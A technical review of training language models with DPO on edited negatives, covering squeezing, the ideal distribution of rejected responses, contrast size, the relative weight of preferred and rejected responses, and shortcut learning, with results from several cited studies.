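Pushing one token down raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones, because of how a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose training adjusts the logits directly and pushes token $b$ down with a step of size $\eta$. The logit of $b$ falls by $\eta(1 - p_b)$, and the logit of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta p_i$. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.80 therefore rises 80 times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.01.

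In a hypothetical version of the clips problem, the model usually gets the answer wrong. It assigns a probability of 15% to the correct total (72), 80% to its usual mistake (82), 0.1% to an implausible total (11), and the remaining 4.9% to one other token. The table shows the effect of a single step with $\eta = 1$, which is much larger than a real step.

| Training step | 72 (%) | 82 (%) | 11 (%) |
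|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 80.0 | 0.10 |
| Push 11 down | 8.7 | 88.7 | 0.02 |
| Push 82 down | 19.8 | 74.3 | 0.11 |
| Push 72 up, as in SFT | 46.3 | 47.4 | 0.13 |
| Push 72 up and 11 down, as in DPO | 32.4 | 63.6 | 0.03 |
| Push 72 up and 82 down, as in DPO | 54.2 | 39.1 | 0.13 |

Pushing 11 down on its own nearly halves the probability of the right answer and strengthens the usual mistake. DPO raises the probability of the right answer whether the rejected number is 11 or 82. The two responses share a context up to the edit, so the side effects of raising one and lowering the other cancel, and the logit of 72 rises by as much as the logit of the rejected number falls. But the right answer reaches only 32.4% when 11 is rejected, compared with 46.3% with no rejected response and 54.2% when 82 is rejected.

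Both steps raise the margin by 2, so the DPO loss is the same after each and does not reflect that one edit was much more useful than the other. Cho and colleagues point to a related problem with the logarithm: reducing a small probability changes the loss a lot. Cutting the probability of an error from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 2.3 to the margin, as much as raising the probability of the right answer from 9% to 90%, although the model would hardly ever have made that error.

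Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs at a time. They tracked preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and several other kinds of text, all of which became less likely. To see where the probability had gone, they also tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Paraphrases of preferred responses lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones, so the models learned something beyond the exact wording.

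In those pairs, the two responses soon diverge, so most of the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and do not cancel. With an edited negative, the contexts differ only after the edit. Ending both responses at the error therefore limits squeezing as well as the problems with later shared words. The example with 72 and 11 shows that an implausible error can still waste the update, even when the preferred response becomes more likely.

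*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images, also attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", meaning rejected responses that the model already handles well. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already separates, but these responses often still have a disproportionate effect.

### Ways to limit squeezing

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting models won 47% of comparisons against models with ordinary SFT before DPO, and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, the share rose from 47% to 60%.

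Running SFT on both responses in a pair seems a poor fit for edited negatives. Ren and Sutherland justify it by noting that both responses are often reasonably good, but an edited negative contains a deliberate error that SFT would teach the model to write. It makes more sense to choose errors the model is already likely to make, as Fodeh and colleagues did when they counted which labels a model confused.

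The loss can also hold other probabilities in place. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, maximize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model on any response, including those outside the pairs. With $\alpha = 0$, the policy learns from rejected responses alone. This worked only with the penalty, which was unnecessary when the policy learned from preferred responses alone. DPO also uses a reference model, but its loss is computed only on responses in the pairs.

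An error that is likely at the start of DPO may become unlikely during training. *Mult-DPO* (2026) addresses this in recommender systems, where the model ranks items instead of writing text. At the start of each pass over the data, the researchers drew new rejected items from the current policy, strongly favouring those it ranked highly, and test results improved. A developer could similarly make new edits during training, based on the mistakes the model still makes.

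### The ideal distribution of rejected responses

How often should each error appear? Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, an earlier version of *Differential Information Distribution*, give a formula for the distribution from which a developer should sample rejected responses:

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target policy, the model the developer wants. The formula assumes that preferred responses come from the reference model's own distribution, which is roughly true if the reference model has had SFT on them. Under that assumption, one can also derive the formula from Pan and colleagues' result by replacing $\pi_w$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, setting the outcome equal to $\pi^*$ and solving for $\pi_l$.

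Suppose the reference model writes the correct total, 72, in 90% of its solutions and a wrong total, 62, in the other 10%, and the target is 99% for 72 and 1% for 62. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 62 a weight of $0.1^2/0.01 = 1$ and 72 a weight of $0.9^2/0.99 = 0.818$. After normalization, 55% of rejected responses should contain 62. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share is only 12%.

In this setting, most of the ideal rejected responses would be correct. The preferred responses are wrong 10% of the time and the ideal rejected responses would be wrong 12% of the time, and DPO learns from that difference. The exponent $1/\beta$, here 10, amplifies it into the required change.

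For edits, the formula favours errors that the model makes often and the target policy would avoid. An error that the reference model almost never makes should almost never appear among the rejected responses, unless the target policy would have to make it rarer by an enormous factor. RISE picks its error types at random, regardless of how rare they are.

However, edited negatives do not meet the formula's assumptions. The preferred responses are all correct, the rejected ones are all wrong, and each rejected response depends on the preferred one. If 62 appears only in rejected responses and 72 only in preferred ones, the best margin is infinite, and minimizing the loss would drive the probability of 62 to zero. How far the probability falls depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the other pairs. The formula is also hard to apply because nobody knows the target policy in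 advance.

Won and colleagues tested the theory on artificial distributions with a known target. When they sampled rejected responses according to the formula, DPO converged on the target and came closer to it than four other losses did. They see the formula as an answer to the dispute over contrast, because it depends on the change the model needs rather than on how far apart two responses are.

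They also suggest that likelihood displacement is a sign that training is changing many kinds of response. In their experiments, such broad changes seemed to matter for following general instructions, while more concentrated changes helped with knowledge questions. They did not test edits, but training on factual edits probably requires concentrated changes, so it would suit knowledge better than general helpfulness.

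### Large and small contrasts

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, support using pairs with large contrasts. They divided each response's log-probability under the reference model by its length. They then kept only pairs whose values differed by at least a set threshold, regardless of which response had the higher value. Pairs with a large gap between these values also tended to differ more in quality, according to GPT-4's ratings.

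On MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B scored 7.40 after DPO on all the UltraFeedback pairs and 7.80 after DPO on the 31% with the largest differences. For Mistral-7B, the best threshold kept 70% of the pairs and raised the score from 6.96 to 7.13. The researchers did not compare these results with random subsets of the same size, so training on less data may account for some of the improvement.

This filter would discard most edited negatives. With the probabilities used earlier, the two responses in the clips pair differ by about 4.5 in log-probability. Nearly all of that difference comes from the one token that makes the answer wrong, but averaging it over roughly 30 tokens gives 0.15 per token, well below the lowest threshold of 0.5.

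Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the contrast more systematically. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean.

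| Score of the rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 42.6 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation below | 47.7 |
| Mean | 47.8 |
| One standard deviation above | 34.6 |

Reducing the gap from four standard deviations to two barely lowered performance, but reducing it to one lowered performance by 13 points. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the decline was steadier, from 32.6% at four standard deviations to 26.8% at two and 21.9% at one. All four models did worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one than when it was two standard deviations below the mean. The researchers suspect overfitting, because pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best results.

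The poor results for small gaps may be weak evidence about edits. When two sampled responses have similar scores, the reward model may have ranked them wrongly, and the real difference between them may lie in several minor features. Changing a digit can leave a response's score almost the same, but there is no doubt which version is correct. Testing the effect of contrast in edits would require varying the size of the edit while keeping it certain which response is better. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they varied the number of faults in smart contracts and found that fewer faults worked better.

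### Does the preferred or the rejected response matter more?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort responses to the same prompts into five levels of quality, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, on different combinations of these levels. The table shows results with UltraFeedback prompts.

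| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Improving the preferred response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected response while keeping the best preferred one moved the score by at most 2.9 points. In a separate comparison, better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening that gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

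GSM8K scores varied little across the trained models, from 78.6% to 80.8%. The strong result therefore reflects a judge's assessment of general answers and is less informative about the kind of correctness that edits usually target.

The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. With preferred responses of the same average quality, scores rose from 34.5% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 80.8% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but fell slightly, from 58.6% to 56.7%, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With poorer preferred responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 1.9 points.

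They also found that DPO comes close to plain SFT if every rejected response is a fresh sample from the current policy. This form of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same preferred responses. The two are close because the gradients of a model's own samples average to zero, so pushing down everything the model writes has no overall direction. Rejected responses contribute more only if they are worse than the model's average in some consistent way. Edited negatives meet that condition if the edits introduce errors.

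Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same Tülu model. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a consistent difference in quality between two responses is enough for a model to improve, even if both are worse than its own. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. Its average rose to 59.3 after they trained it to prefer responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averaged 45.8, to those from an even weaker 0.5B model. Training it instead to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's raised its average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from Tülu 3's own preference data, which used much stronger models.

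SFT on preferred responses from weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5. These results are hard to reconcile with the account of Pan and colleagues, who considered it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its preferred responses.

Both groups may be right about different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues found that improving the preferred responses helped until they were about as good as the model's own, and made little difference after that. Some of Pan and colleagues' weaker preferred responses may have been below that level. Widening the gap in quality helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, but not beyond that. The groups also used different tests. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average it with tests of mathematics,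 knowledge and code.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers another possible explanation. In its experiments, the preferred responses accounted for most of DPO's effect on prompts like those in training, while the rejected responses affected how the model answered unfamiliar prompts, and only later in training. A comparison of final scores on one kind of prompt could miss that contribution. The effect on win rates was unclear.

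DPO does not always improve a model, even when the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Training Tülu to prefer responses from the 72B Qwen model to those from the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse and lowered the probability of both responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was suppressing text much better than Tülu could write itself. Using a slightly edited copy of an excellent answer as the rejected response has the same drawback, because almost all of the copy is also excellent.

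They also analysed a much simpler learner, logistic regression, in which one imperfect teacher supplies the preferred labels and another supplies the rejected ones. Let $a_0$, $a_w$ and $a_l$ measure how closely the student, the preferred-label teacher and the rejected-label teacher agree with the truth, with 1 for perfect agreement. The useful part of the signal is $(a_w - a_l)(1 - a_0^2)$, and the student improves if this outweighs the part that reinforces its errors. The first factor is why only the difference between the teachers matters. The second shrinks as the student improves, which may be one reason RISE helped Qwen2.5-7B less than weaker models.

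In an experiment similar to damaging a model's own good answers, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the preference. So a model can improve slightly without seeing any text better than its own. They propose extending the idea through targeted corruption of existing responses, but did not try it.

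### Shortcuts

A model can learn to avoid edited negatives without learning to avoid the errors in them. If one language model edits all the rejected responses and none of the chosen ones, DPO may teach the policy to avoid phrases the editor uses often. Ren and Sutherland found that fine-tuning a model on one response written by ChatGPT made other ChatGPT responses more likely too, regardless of their meaning, which they describe as a kind of fingerprint. DPO could just as easily make responses with the editor's fingerprint less likely.

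If the same editor also made a harmless change to the preferred response, its habits would appear in both responses, and the model would be less likely to learn to tell them apart by those habits. A program that only changes a number adds no phrasing of its own, but the model may still learn to recognize rejected responses by the number if the program tends to choose unusual values.

The model may also learn to avoid only one narrow type of error. Training it to reject wrong sums could improve its arithmetic without improving how well it reads the problem. RISE's error counts fit that pattern. After training, the model made fewer wrong substitutions and omitted fewer terms, but it had more misunderstandings.

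Held-out pairs from the same editor cannot reveal either shortcut, because they share the habits and error types of the training pairs. A better test is to train on edited negatives and then measure errors that the model makes on its own. To build test pairs, a developer can collect the model's wrong responses from before training, correct each one with as few changes as possible and check how often training increases the margin in favour of the correction. Other kinds of pair help to explain a poor result:

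| Test pairs | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|
| New edits by the same editor | The model has not learned the training task |
| The same error types, made by another editor | It relies on the first editor's habits |
| Other error types, made by the same editor | It has learned only a narrow set of errors |
| The model's own errors, minimally corrected | Its learning does not carry over to real mistakes |

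The developer should also have the trained model write new responses and count the errors, since a larger margin does not always change what a model writes. One important control is SFT on the preferred responses, which shows how much of the improvement requires no rejected responses. SFT accounted for most of RISE's gain on MATH. Another important control is DPO with harmless edits as the rejected responses, which shows how much of the improvement comes from learning to recognize edited text.

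Wu and colleagues have come closest to running this test, though they trained models to notice errors and used SFT, not DPO. They cut off each solution right after its first error and let the model continue. In multiplication, Gemma-3-1B recognized 83% of injected errors but only 20% of those made by a model trained on clean solutions. Training with injected errors raised the Qwen and Llama models' accuracy in Sudoku by about 10 points but did not raise Gemma's, and it brought little or no improvement in multiplication.

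The injected errors looked like real mistakes, so checking their realism would not have revealed the problem. For 70% of the Qwen model's faulty multiplications, the error generator had more than a 15% chance of producing exactly the same wrong step.

Several DPO experiments cover part of the test. Xu and colleagues counted natural errors after training with RISE, and Zhou and colleagues measured mentions of absent objects in new image descriptions after training with POVID, but neither group compared those results with performance on new edits. Both groups also trained on data other than edited pairs. Nobody appears to have run the whole comparison on a model trained with DPO on edited negatives alone.

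RISE would be a convenient place to start because Xu and colleagues already have a version of Qwen2-7B trained only on edited pairs, and wrong solutions in which GPT-4o has identified the first wrong step. Correcting that step in each solution would supply the missing test pairs.
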